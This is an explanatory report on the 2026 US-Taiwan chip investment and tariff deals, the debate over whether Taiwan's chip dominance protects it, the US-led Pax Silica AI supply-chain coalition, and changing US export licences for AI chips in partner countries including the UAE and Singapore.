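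In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging company, announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. Amkor aims to start before TSMC's own packaging plant does, but it may still not be possible to make AI chips entirely in the United States in early 2028. UDN reports that Amkor will help with the second half of CoWoS, mounting the assembly on its base, and will handle a different method used by Apple. The first half of CoWoS, joining processor and memory, may have to wait for TSMC's plant. Most of the memory will still come from South Korea.

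### The deal of January 2026

On 15 January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on investment through the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart in Washington, which stand in for embassies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* sets out the terms. Taiwanese companies are to make at least $250 billion of new direct investments in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan will also provide "at least" $250 billion in credit guarantees to bring over the rest of the supply chain. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, described the guarantees as "up to" $250 billion, according to Focus Taiwan.

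The difference between a floor and a ceiling matters because Taipei has started small. It plans to provide the guarantees in five phases, and Cheng put the first fund at $1.25 billion (UDN's *301關稅15%不疊加、ART與台積電 政院關鍵問答一次看*). A guarantee fund can back loans worth several times its own size, but this one is half a per cent of the headline figure. In early December the head of Taiwan's National Development Council said the government would not rush to open a second phase (UDN's *MOU首期挹注8億美元融資*).

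Whether the companies have met their own $250 billion commitment depends on which investments count as new. TSMC added $100 billion to its planned American investment in July 2026, bringing it to $265 billion. President Trump put the total at $365 billion at the December groundbreaking, but TSMC said its plan had not changed. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, says about $200 billion of TSMC's plan dates from after Trump took office. He adds $55 billion that makers of servers and chip supplies have said they intend to invest, for a total of about $255 billion, as UDN's *美車零關稅還要過兩關* reports. But TSMC had announced half of the $200 billion in March 2025, ten months before the memorandum. Without that half, the total is about $155 billion.

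It is also unclear how much the deal changed TSMC's plans. In *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the Commerce Department presented the July increase as a result of the agreement. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the same release that the increase was "to support the strong multi-year demand" from American customers. Cheng says the companies choose their own investments and that the government negotiates tariff relief for them.

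### Tariffs as the means of enforcement

The Commerce Department's fact sheet gives no deadline for the $250 billion and no penalty for missing it. The pressure to invest comes from tariffs. Chips and other technology products make up over 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States, and Washington has been preparing duties on chips under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. A Taiwanese company that builds American capacity will be able to import a quota of chips duty-free. The quota is 2.5 times the planned capacity during construction and falls to 1.5 times the new capacity once construction is finished.

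Take a company that builds a plant for 20,000 wafers a month. It could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. Since the plant would then be making 20,000 itself, the company could still supply 50,000 in all, and the American-made share would be

$$\frac{1}{1+1.5} = 40\%$$

A company that wanted to sell more than its quota would have to pay duty or build more in the United States, and one that built nothing there would have no quota.

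None of this had taken effect by late November because Washington had not yet announced the chip tariffs, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. Taiwan has made concessions to protect most of its exports from a tariff that does not yet exist. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that the tariff was coming for companies that do not make chips in the United States.

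The United States has had to find a new legal basis for the rest of the tariff deal. It had promised to cap its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, but the Supreme Court struck down the basis for those tariffs. The administration turned to Section 301, which deals with unfair trade practices, and in July imposed a 10% duty on some Taiwanese goods over forced labour. In November it proposed replacing that duty with a 15% one over excess manufacturing capacity. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027. Taipei expects to end up where it was in January 2026, but it made its investment promises in return for a tariff rate that Washington has since had to re-establish.

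A second document, AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* of February 2026, covers more than tariffs. The United States may end the deal and bring back its reciprocal tariff if Taiwan signs a digital trade agreement with a "covered nation", a term in American law for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Taiwan is to adopt measures of equivalent effect, against sources the two sides agree on, when Washington restricts imports from a third country on security grounds and notifies Taiwan. Either side can also leave on six months' notice.

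Taiwan's legislature must approve this agreement, and the government had not submitted it by 4 December, but officials are already acting on it. Kung said in October that Taiwan would put AI servers and the most advanced chips on its own export-control list because it had "made quite some commitments" in the agreement (The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*). Shipping restricted AI hardware to China would become a crime in Taiwan for the first time.

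### The 40% target and Taiwan's limits

The best-known figure in the dispute, 40%, does not appear in the fact sheet. Lutnick has said he wants to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, while the Stimson Center describes the goal as meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic plants by the end of Trump's term. These are very different amounts. If Taiwan can make 100 wafers and American customers need 60, for example, moving 40% of Taiwan's capacity would bring production of 40 wafers to the United States, two thirds of what Americans need, while meeting 40% of American demand would take 24.

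Cheng called Lutnick's goal unrealistic. Even the smaller target looks hard to meet by January 2029, when only two or three of the ten chip plants TSMC plans in Arizona are likely to be in volume production. TSMC also plans two packaging plants there.

Taipei's firmest condition is that, in Cheng's words, the "most advanced R&D and manufacturing processes must be carried out first in Taiwan". In late 2025 officials described this as an "N-2" rule, under which a plant abroad may use only processes at least two generations behind the newest in Taiwan. TSMC began mass production of 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan in December 2022, while its first Arizona plant still makes 4-nanometre ones.

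The gap between Arizona and Taiwan is narrowing, since TSMC has brought forward its 2-nanometre process in Arizona by a year. The rule need not stop this, because its limit moves as TSMC develops newer processes. The third and fourth Arizona plants will use the 2-nanometre family, and TSMC plans to start a later generation, A13, in 2029. As long as TSMC keeps introducing new processes in Taiwan on schedule, it can move older ones abroad without breaking the rule. The rule would restrict the move if TSMC's research slowed, or if Washington demanded that new processes start in both places at once.

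### What losing the supply would cost

*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, estimates that makers of electronic devices would lose about $490 billion in revenue if every Taiwanese foundry stopped for a year. The estimate assumes that the rest of the world economy would carry on. If the foundries never reopened, replacing them would take at least three years and $350 billion.

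The $490 billion estimate is probably too low today because it covers only device makers' sales and predates the boom in AI spending. Three years to replace Taiwan's chipmaking capacity also looks optimistic. TSMC took more than four years to open one plant in Arizona, in peacetime and with help available from its engineers in Taiwan. Builders replacing all of Taiwan's capacity at once would be waiting for the same ASML machines.

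In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated a much larger cost of about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output, for a war over Taiwan, and about half as much for a blockade. The war scenario assumes that the United States joins the fighting, and it includes disrupted shipping, trade sanctions and a financial shock as well as the loss of chips. In this scenario, China's output falls by 16.7% and that of the United States by 6.7%. China's loss is 0.63% in Bhattathiripad and Veetil's model, which breaks off only its trade with Taiwan.

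### Does dependence protect Taiwan?

David Sacks, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the "silicon shield" as the idea that Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking will protect it from attack. In one version of the argument, the United States would defend Taiwan to keep access to its chips. In another, China would hold back because a war would destroy a supply that it also needs.

The Stimson Center argues that the United States has a direct interest in Taiwan's security because American companies have spent enormous sums on AI and cannot get the chips anywhere else in the volumes they need. One objection is that factories in Arizona reduce that interest. The price formula of Clayton and colleagues can be used to estimate by how much. With $s = 2$, a buyer that gets 90% of its supply from Taiwan would see its costs rise tenfold in a cut-off. If American plants met 40% of demand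 and Taiwan supplied 90% of the remainder, Taiwan's share would be 54%, and costs would roughly double. On the logarithmic measure, moving 40% of the supply removes about two thirds of the loss.

That overstates the effect for now, because Arizona's processors still need Taiwanese packaging. Some American production could even make the United States more likely to help Taiwan, at least until it no longer needs the island. According to the council's article, the United States does not want to be unable to fight a war over Taiwan because it cannot get chips for its weapons. A country in that position might prefer to stay out. The United States also has reasons besides chips to support Taiwan, since Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded.

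The version about Beijing faces a different difficulty. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence restrains a state only while its leaders expect trade to continue. His reasoning can be written as

$$E = qB - (1-q)C$$

where $E$ is the expected value of staying at peace, $q$ is the chance that trade continues, $B$ is the gain if it does, and $C$ is the cost of being cut off. Take a state with $B = 10$ and $C = 20$, whose leaders put the value of going to war at −3. If they are 90% sure of continued trade, peace is worth 7. If they are only 50% sure, it is worth −5, and war looks better. A less dependent state, with $B$ and $C$ both at 5, would still choose peace at 50%, since peace would then be worth 0. Once leaders grow pessimistic, then, heavy dependence makes war more likely. Japan's decision to attack in 1941, after the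 United States had cut off its oil, is one of Copeland's main cases.

For the best AI chips, $q$ is already low. American export controls, including rules on which designers a foundry may serve, keep most of these chips out of China, and Taiwan is about to add criminal penalties. But Washington has not been consistent. In 2026 it cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to around ten Chinese companies. China also still buys large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan and could expect to keep doing so.

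Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, accept Copeland's point for goods such as oil, which an invader can seize, but think that chips are different. A conquered TSMC plant would still need Dutch machines, American software and Japanese chemicals, and the suppliers would stop sending them. ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the most advanced machines remotely. In the formula, these obstacles lower the value of war rather than raise the value of peace. Pham and Scholten call the arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

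Their argument applies well to an invasion meant to capture the factories, but Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips. It also doesn't fully account for the possibility that China would act out of spite. If China cannot buy the best chips anyway, losing the factories would hurt it less than it would hurt the United States, which could make a blockade more tempting. Pham and Scholten acknowledge that controls have this kind of effect, because each one gives China a reason to replace what it can no longer count on buying.

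They worry less about Arizona than about American policy as a whole, because a TSMC plant there spreads the risk while leaving the United States dependent on its allies. They are concerned that the United States will try to copy the entire chain at home. The January memorandum goes some way toward this, since its credit guarantees are meant to help establish the "full semiconductor supply chain and ecosystem" in the United States.

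### Chips on one side, security on the other

If the arrangement broke down, the United States would lose a supply of chips. The loss would be enormous at first, but the United States could eventually replace that supply with enough money and time, and each plant that opens in Arizona reduces the potential loss. Taiwan would lose the support of its main arms supplier, which it could not replace through investment. Few governments recognise Taiwan. When it endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in January 2026, it did so in a joint statement with Washington, not as a signatory.

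Trade figures are a poor guide to which government can put pressure on the other, because they leave out military support. Withdrawing that support is the largest threat Washington could add to a demand about factories, and American officials need not mention it. The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) reports that the chairman of Foxconn told a trade show in September that companies had to learn to make things "with Taiwan, not in Taiwan". Tien Wu of ASE, the world's largest chip packager, agreed, saying, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that."

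Taiwan has little to threaten the United States with in return. Withholding chips would hurt American companies within weeks, but it would also anger the one country that might come to the island's defence and strengthen the case for moving the factories. The United States could hardly threaten to abandon Taiwan outright while the largest American companies depend on TSMC, so it uses tariffs, which it can raise or lower without putting the chip supply at risk.

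Taiwan is also exchanging factories for support that may not last as long as they do. A factory in Phoenix will stay there, under American law, whatever happens to relations between the governments, while each new president and Congress can reconsider American support. Sacks reports a fear in Taiwan that the United States will "hollow out" the island before abandoning it. That order makes sense, because abandoning Taiwan would do less harm to the United States once the factories had moved. Taiwan's main protection against this is keeping the newest manufacturing processes at home, so that American companies need the island for each new generation of chips, as long as TSMC stays ahead of Samsung and Intel.

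## Pax Silica, the US-led AI supply chain coalition

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to bring friendly governments together on everything AI requires, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. By late October 2026 it had 26 signatories, including every allied government with a major chokepoint in the chip supply chain except Taiwan's. Taiwan had endorsed the coalition's principles that January but was not a signatory. The coalition's two declarations do not oblige signatories to supply each other with anything, and they contain nothing as definite as the import quotas, investment targets and notice period for leaving in Taiwan's agreements with the United States.

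### Who has signed what

Seven governments signed the founding declaration, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Other accounts give higher numbers, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* puts the number at eleven. The counts differ partly because some governments, including those of the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), attended the first meeting but signed later.

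The table combines ITIF's totals with the membership lists in The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* and ABC Color's *EE.UU., destaca energía y minerales críticos de Paraguay para “superinteligencia”* (2026).

| Date | Total | New signatories |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 | United States, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel |
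| January to early June 2026 | 14 | Qatar, UAE, India, Sweden, Finland, Norway, Philippines |
| June 2026 summit | 24 | European Union, Germany, Netherlands, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Kazakhstan |
| By August 2026 | 25 | Italy |
| 23 October 2026 | 26 | Paraguay |

The State Department describes the signatories as 26 countries, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos incorporó a Paraguay a la declaración Pax Silica* (2026), but one of the 26 is the European Union. Six EU members have also signed individually: Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Italy calls its signature complementary to the EU's, according to Decode39's *Italy signs the Pax Silica declaration*. France takes part only through the EU.

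The European Commission announced the EU's accession on 25 June in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). According to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026), a Commission official had travelled to the United States two days earlier to sign, with a mandate from the member governments. Those governments had disagreed about joining. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that France and several others asked who would run the initiative and whether it could limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour. France had called the pact an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*.

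Others have looser ties to Pax Silica. Estonia became an observer on 25 June, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Lithuania's foreign minister said in September that his country planned to sign (Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026)), but it was not on the October list. Taiwan, Canada and the OECD had guest status at the start. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, about expanding access to AI, has 35 signatories, so reports that give that number are not counting Pax Silica members.

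Ten members, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE, went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The Tribune, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. It is unclear whether they did. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December, still reported ten signatories, but it was dated 17 November, too early to show whether the others had signed. If the Netherlands did not sign, the declaration lacks the only country that makes EUV machines.

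### What the texts would be worth in a dispute

The *Pax Silica Declaration* fits on two pages. Most of its sentences begin with phrases such as "we believe", "we seek" and "we encourage", which describe attitudes and impose no duties. It comes closest to a promise about supply where it says that members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which commits them only to trying. The declaration also doesn't define a trusted partner or state that every signatory is one, so a government could refuse access to another member without contradicting the text.

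The San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today published in full with a State Department introduction, is more specific about what members want to protect, but not about what they owe each other.

| What a member might need | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Supply in a shortage | members "will endeavor" to provide access | members recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access" |
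| Notice before another member restricts exports | – | – |
| A way to settle disputes | – | – |
| A vote on new controls | – (members act "as appropriate") | – (working groups to follow) |
| Terms for leaving | – | – |

Neither declaration gives members priority over countries that merely buy American technology if supplies are disrupted. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, predicts that members would get this priority, and Washington may intend that. A supply clause could also settle how members share a shortage among themselves. If a fire halved South Korea's output of high-bandwidth memory, for example, the clause could determine whether buyers in every member country took the same cut or some came first. Without such a clause, the manufacturers and their governments would decide at the time.

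The declarations' lack of a notice clause matters just as much. In July 2019 Japan gave South Korea three days' warning before it tightened licensing for chip materials. The two countries have now signed both declarations, but Japan could do the same again without breaching either. The United States could likewise refuse Samsung and SK Hynix their 2027 licences for factories in China. It issued new licence rules affecting some members within days of the San Francisco signing.

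The lack of obligations also protects the other members from Washington. Both declarations support cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own policy. The Netherlands could therefore sign in June and oppose the MATCH Act in December without contradicting itself. American officials can cite the cooperation passage when they press the Dutch to restrict ASML further, but it gives them no legal claim.

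The San Francisco Declaration adds definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. It treats a technology as sensitive if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would give them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the members. Goods, software, knowledge, components and the equipment used to make them can all qualify. Critical infrastructure covers ports, communications, energy and the digital systems that run them, where disruption or hostile control would cause significant harm.

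These definitions don't name any products. The Tribune reports that the signatories want to draw up a joint list of critical technologies, which would be harder to agree on. An older DUV machine might count as sensitive because Chinese factories use such machines to make AI processors, or it might not, because they also use them to make chips for cars. The declaration has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the Dutch and American governments about such a machine.

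In the declaration itself the signatories resolve to set up working groups, without naming them. The State Department's introduction proposes five:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key industries
- supply chain cooperation
- "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs"
- AI security and resilience

Neither document gives the groups a chair, a deadline or a rule for making decisions. The declaration refers to "super intelligence" because President Trump had ordered the US government to call AI that, according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026). A footnote states that for some participants the term means artificial intelligence.

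### What members bring and what they want

Helberg calls Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities", and some of those capabilities are much harder to replace than others. The Netherlands brings ASML's machines, Germany the lenses and lasers inside them, Japan the photoresists for EUV lithography, and South Korea memory. Companies in all four countries were selling to American customers long before the coalition existed, so membership gives them little new access. The European Commission said it was joining for better coordination and new opportunities for European business. These governments probably also want a say in which technologies count as sensitive, since their own companies would bear much of the cost of new controls.

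Governments that contribute money and electricity want more from the United States. The UAE has large state investment funds and is building a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Investing News Network's *Pax Silica* (2026), an article on an investors' website. When the country joined in January, its minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, said he expected access to technology that many countries cannot get, a place in discussions, and faster approval from the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks (The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026)). None of these appears in the declaration as a commitment. Al Hajeri also expected an AI investment deal with South Korea, which suggests that some of the value of membership may come from agreements that do not involve the United States.

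Among the other members, Singapore has 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and makes about a fifth of the world's chipmaking equipment. Britain's technology companies raised $23.6 billion in venture capital in 2025, as much as those of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain combined, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. Israel offers experience in cybersecurity and defence. Erez Askal, who heads its AI directorate, describes the San Francisco Declaration as a form of "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries protect their technological independence through alliances (Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*).

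India was not a founding member, which came as a shock there after two years of technology agreements with Washington. Access to American AI technology is a large part of what membership offers India. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, noted in March that the coalition's offer of access did not yet come with licensing requirements. The coalition's declaration contained none, but it did not prevent Washington from adding them later.

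The largest group of members contributes minerals. China mines 69% of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90% of them, so ore from friendly countries often has to be refined there. The Elcano Royal Institute expects some dependence on China to last at least a decade even if members build alternatives. Australia already has a significant producer in Lynas Rare Earths. Newer members such as the Philippines and Paraguay hope to use their resources to develop industry. The Philippine government wants to use its copper and nickel to move beyond low-margin chip packaging, though it faces local resistance. Paraguay offers minerals and hydroelectric power, and President Santiago Peña said joining would turn Paraguayans from consumers of technology into producers. The US announcement that Paraguay had joined included no projects, companies, deadlines or sums of money.

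### Money promised and money spent

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. That is less than the price of one of ASML's most expensive machines. The department said it would work with Congress to allocate the money, and hoped that private investors and state-owned funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet, examined the public records but could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or how much the department had spent.

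The coalition's best-developed project is a scheme to speed trusted cargo through Panama. American officials presented it at the June summit as the Pax Pass, along with a consortium of investors (The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026)). On 12 August the State Department invited bids for what appears to be the same system, now called Silicon Highway, and closed applications eight days later. It described a commitment of up to $50 million for the Panama pilot and a possible extension to other countries, but the official grant listing gave total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times had found no sign of an award by 17 November. The $0 figure may be a clerical matter, and an award may have been made but not yet entered in public databases.

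The system would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use AI to estimate the risk of each shipment. Cryptographic checks would help show that nobody had altered the records. Customs officers could then let a trusted company's servers through and spend their time on suspicious containers. Panamanian law would still govern whether cargo could enter or leave.

Whoever ran the platform would also learn who was sending sensitive goods where, an advantage of the kind Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect." This data could let American officials spot chips on their way to China through a third country, but it would also expose the business of companies that had done nothing wrong. The bidding documents do not settle how much of the data each government would see, or how a company could appeal if the system wrongly treated it as risky. These questions matter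 most to smaller members, whose exporters could lose fast clearance at a port they do not control.

The Tribune mentions two other sums for separate programmes. The United States, India, Japan and Australia announced plans in November for more than $85 million in assistance to spread trusted AI infrastructure in the Indo-Pacific. Washington also allocated $10 million for recycling critical minerals in India and Southeast Asia.

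### The argument over a loose coalition

Supporters think the coalition has grown partly because it imposes no obligations. Its membership almost quadrupled in under a year. In IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), Helberg stresses its flexibility and its focus on practical projects. Binding agreements take longer. The trade agreement that Taiwan and the United States signed in February 2026 had still not reached Taiwan's legislature in December, even though it involved only two governments. A treaty with firm rules on exports to China might also have kept out the Netherlands, which is now resisting such rules.

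Helberg also argues that the chain crosses too many borders for any one government to see all of it. He told the Financial Times that one country may have the engineers who design a chip, another the equipment to make it and a third the port it leaves from. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region controls over 65% of the world market. Governments could find more of these weaknesses by pooling what they know. When Samsung switched to Belgian photoresist in 2019, for example, customs data did not show that the factory making it was partly Japanese-owned. A working group that compared ownership records could have found this without any member promising to supply anything. But companies would have to share commercially sensitive information, which the declarations do not provide for.

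Critics doubt that a coalition with so little structure can achieve much. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, Christopher Cytera objects that the membership criteria are unclear and the commitments vague. He also complains that Germany, the Netherlands and the EU are absent, but they have since joined. His objection to the criteria has held up better. The Elcano Royal Institute had explained the early membership as a club for countries at the technological frontier, which is hard to reconcile with the later addition of El Salvador and Paraguay. Wider membership helps with minerals and ports, but it also makes being a "trusted partner" less useful for claiming scarce chips, because more countries can make the same claim.

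Cytera quotes Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, who describes the imbalance between the United States and the other members as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Chavez's example is that the US government allowed the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee while asking partners to coordinate their own export controls. A binding rule would have constrained the United States more than any other member, because it has the most controls to change and the most technology to withhold, so Washington has little reason to offer one.

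The declaration is non-binding and has no exit terms, so a government can leave whenever it likes. But Freilich's *Pax Silica* quotes the French economist Julien Pillot, who warns that if Europe spends years building systems to American standards, leaving could become so expensive that it has no real choice but to stay. That risk depends on what members build. They could easily abandon a shared database of supply risks, but not data centres full of American chips and software.

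Mineral producers could face a similar problem. Suppose a company spends $500 million on a rare-earth refinery in a member country and must sell at $60 a kilogram to break even. If Chinese refiners cut their price to $45, the refinery loses $15 on every kilogram it sells at that price. Members agreed in the founding declaration that coordination against dumping is "essential", but none of them has to buy from the refinery or pay more than the Chinese price. The company would be wise to get a purchase contract from a customer or a government before investing.

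European leaders have not relied on membership alone for protection. At a conference in Paris in early December 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe had to invest where its dependence was riskiest. Eight large companies, including ASML, pledged to work together on European AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, over ten times the sum Washington has proposed for the Pax Silica Fund.

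## US licences for AI chips in partner countries

Joining Pax Silica does not give a country the right to buy American AI chips. Access depends on US export licensing, which Washington reorganised twice between January 2025 and November 2026. The Biden administration planned to cap sales to most of the world, including several NATO allies. The Trump administration dropped the caps, left many partners free to buy and negotiated separately with others such as the UAE. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for five more countries. A data centre anywhere in the world may now also need a licence to rent its existing chips to Chinese customers.

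### Country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but eased the requirement for trusted destinations and buyers. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in unrestricted countries, so controls aimed only at China left other routes open. It also wanted the large clusters used to train the most advanced models located where the risk of theft or resale was low.

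*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the rule sorted countries. Eighteen allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, could buy freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusal. Nearly all other countries faced caps, including the NATO members Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, as well as Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, India and the UAE.

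BIS set the caps in units of total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power:

$$TPP = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. CSIS expressed the caps as numbers of H100s.

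| What a capped country or its companies could buy | Limit in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Small orders, with notice to BIS but no licence | 1,699 |
| The country's total allocation through 2027 | 49,901 |
| A local company that passed a US security review | about 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 |

The small orders did not count towards the country's total. American cloud providers had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one capped country.

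Because the caps were set in terms of computing power, newer chips used them up faster. CSIS calculates that an allocation of 50,000 H100s would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,000 of its GB300s. The buyer would get the same computing power but fall further behind countries that could buy without limit. If chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, the estimate CSIS uses, a fixed allocation would cover only a third as many of the newest chips after three years.

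CSIS infers that Washington chose the uncapped countries partly for how closely their export controls and enforcement matched its own. Poland was capped despite its strong support for US security policy. Germany was not, so the caps also divided the European Union's single market.

Defenders of the rule pointed out that few capped countries planned to install anywhere near 50,000 advanced chips. CSIS replied that the rule still forbade the others from making such plans. It expected some of these countries to build a cheaper set of AI tools that did not depend on Washington, perhaps based on Chinese models that anyone can download. The limits would certainly have affected Malaysia, where developers planned about 3.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2027. Oracle alone intended to invest $6.5 billion there, probably too much to stay within the 7% limit.

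The UAE might have gained from the rule, because its companies already needed a licence for any advanced AI chip and the rule would have let them place small orders without one.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and BIS later used it in its dealings with the UAE.

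### The UAE's separate terms

With the caps gone, BIS went back to the list of destinations it had used before January 2025, which covered China, other embargoed countries and some countries that BIS grouped together over concerns such as missile technology, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The UAE was on the list and had to negotiate, while companies in Poland and Singapore, which were not on it, could import AI chips without a licence unless the buyer was Chinese-owned or the use was restricted.

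The US and the UAE agreed a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump when they also announced the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that month that a preliminary version would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and most of the rest to American companies building there. The annual limit would be ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the country for the whole period to 2027. In return, the UAE committed to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

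BIS turned part of this into regulation in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into a more trusted export group, whose members can normally import AI chips without a licence. But BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted only named recipients. For the most powerful chips, it based that requirement on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing clause, which it was not enforcing against countries such as Poland.

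| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for AI chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | no | – |
| G42 and Core42 | no | approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | no | approval extends to their subsidiaries |
| MGX, an investment company | yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | yes | can ask to join the list, with a decision due within 30 days |

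The condition on G42 and Core42 is unusual. American export rules generally determine a company's nationality by where it and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If BIS uses that test here, the two companies would have to move their legal home, and perhaps change their ownership, to keep their approval. They could instead apply to stay on the list as Emirati companies, but by then they would have data centres full of American chips that need replacements and upgrades. Those data centres, like Samsung's factory in Xi'an, would make further American demands harder to refuse.

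The UAE thus promised large investments and got access that Polish companies had without any deal. Unlike Poland, it also got a list in American regulations that names its own companies as approved buyers. But three of the four terms that favour Emirati companies or agencies depend on BIS's continued approval, and the two most important companies faced a deadline nine months after BIS published the terms.

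### Licences for five more countries

Singapore and the other founding members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. So did the UAE, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). BIS released its new rule the next day, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than other countries to let chips reach China. It also keeps the July terms for the UAE.

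| Buyer's location | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan | no cap | no licence | no licence |
| Poland | capped | no licence | no licence |
| Singapore, Malaysia | capped | no licence | licence, unless the recipient is US-headquartered |
| UAE | capped | licence, with exemptions for named recipients from July 2026 | licence, with the same exemptions |

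The table leaves out the restrictions on Chinese-owned buyers, which apply in every country.

BIS will decide applications for the five countries case by case. It will consider how effective each country's own export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). But BIS will presume approval of applications for the UAE, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

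Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the supplier files a monthly report. The report must list the buyer, its ultimate parent, any further users, the product, its processing performance and the quantity. BIS therefore learns what American cloud providers are installing in Singapore.

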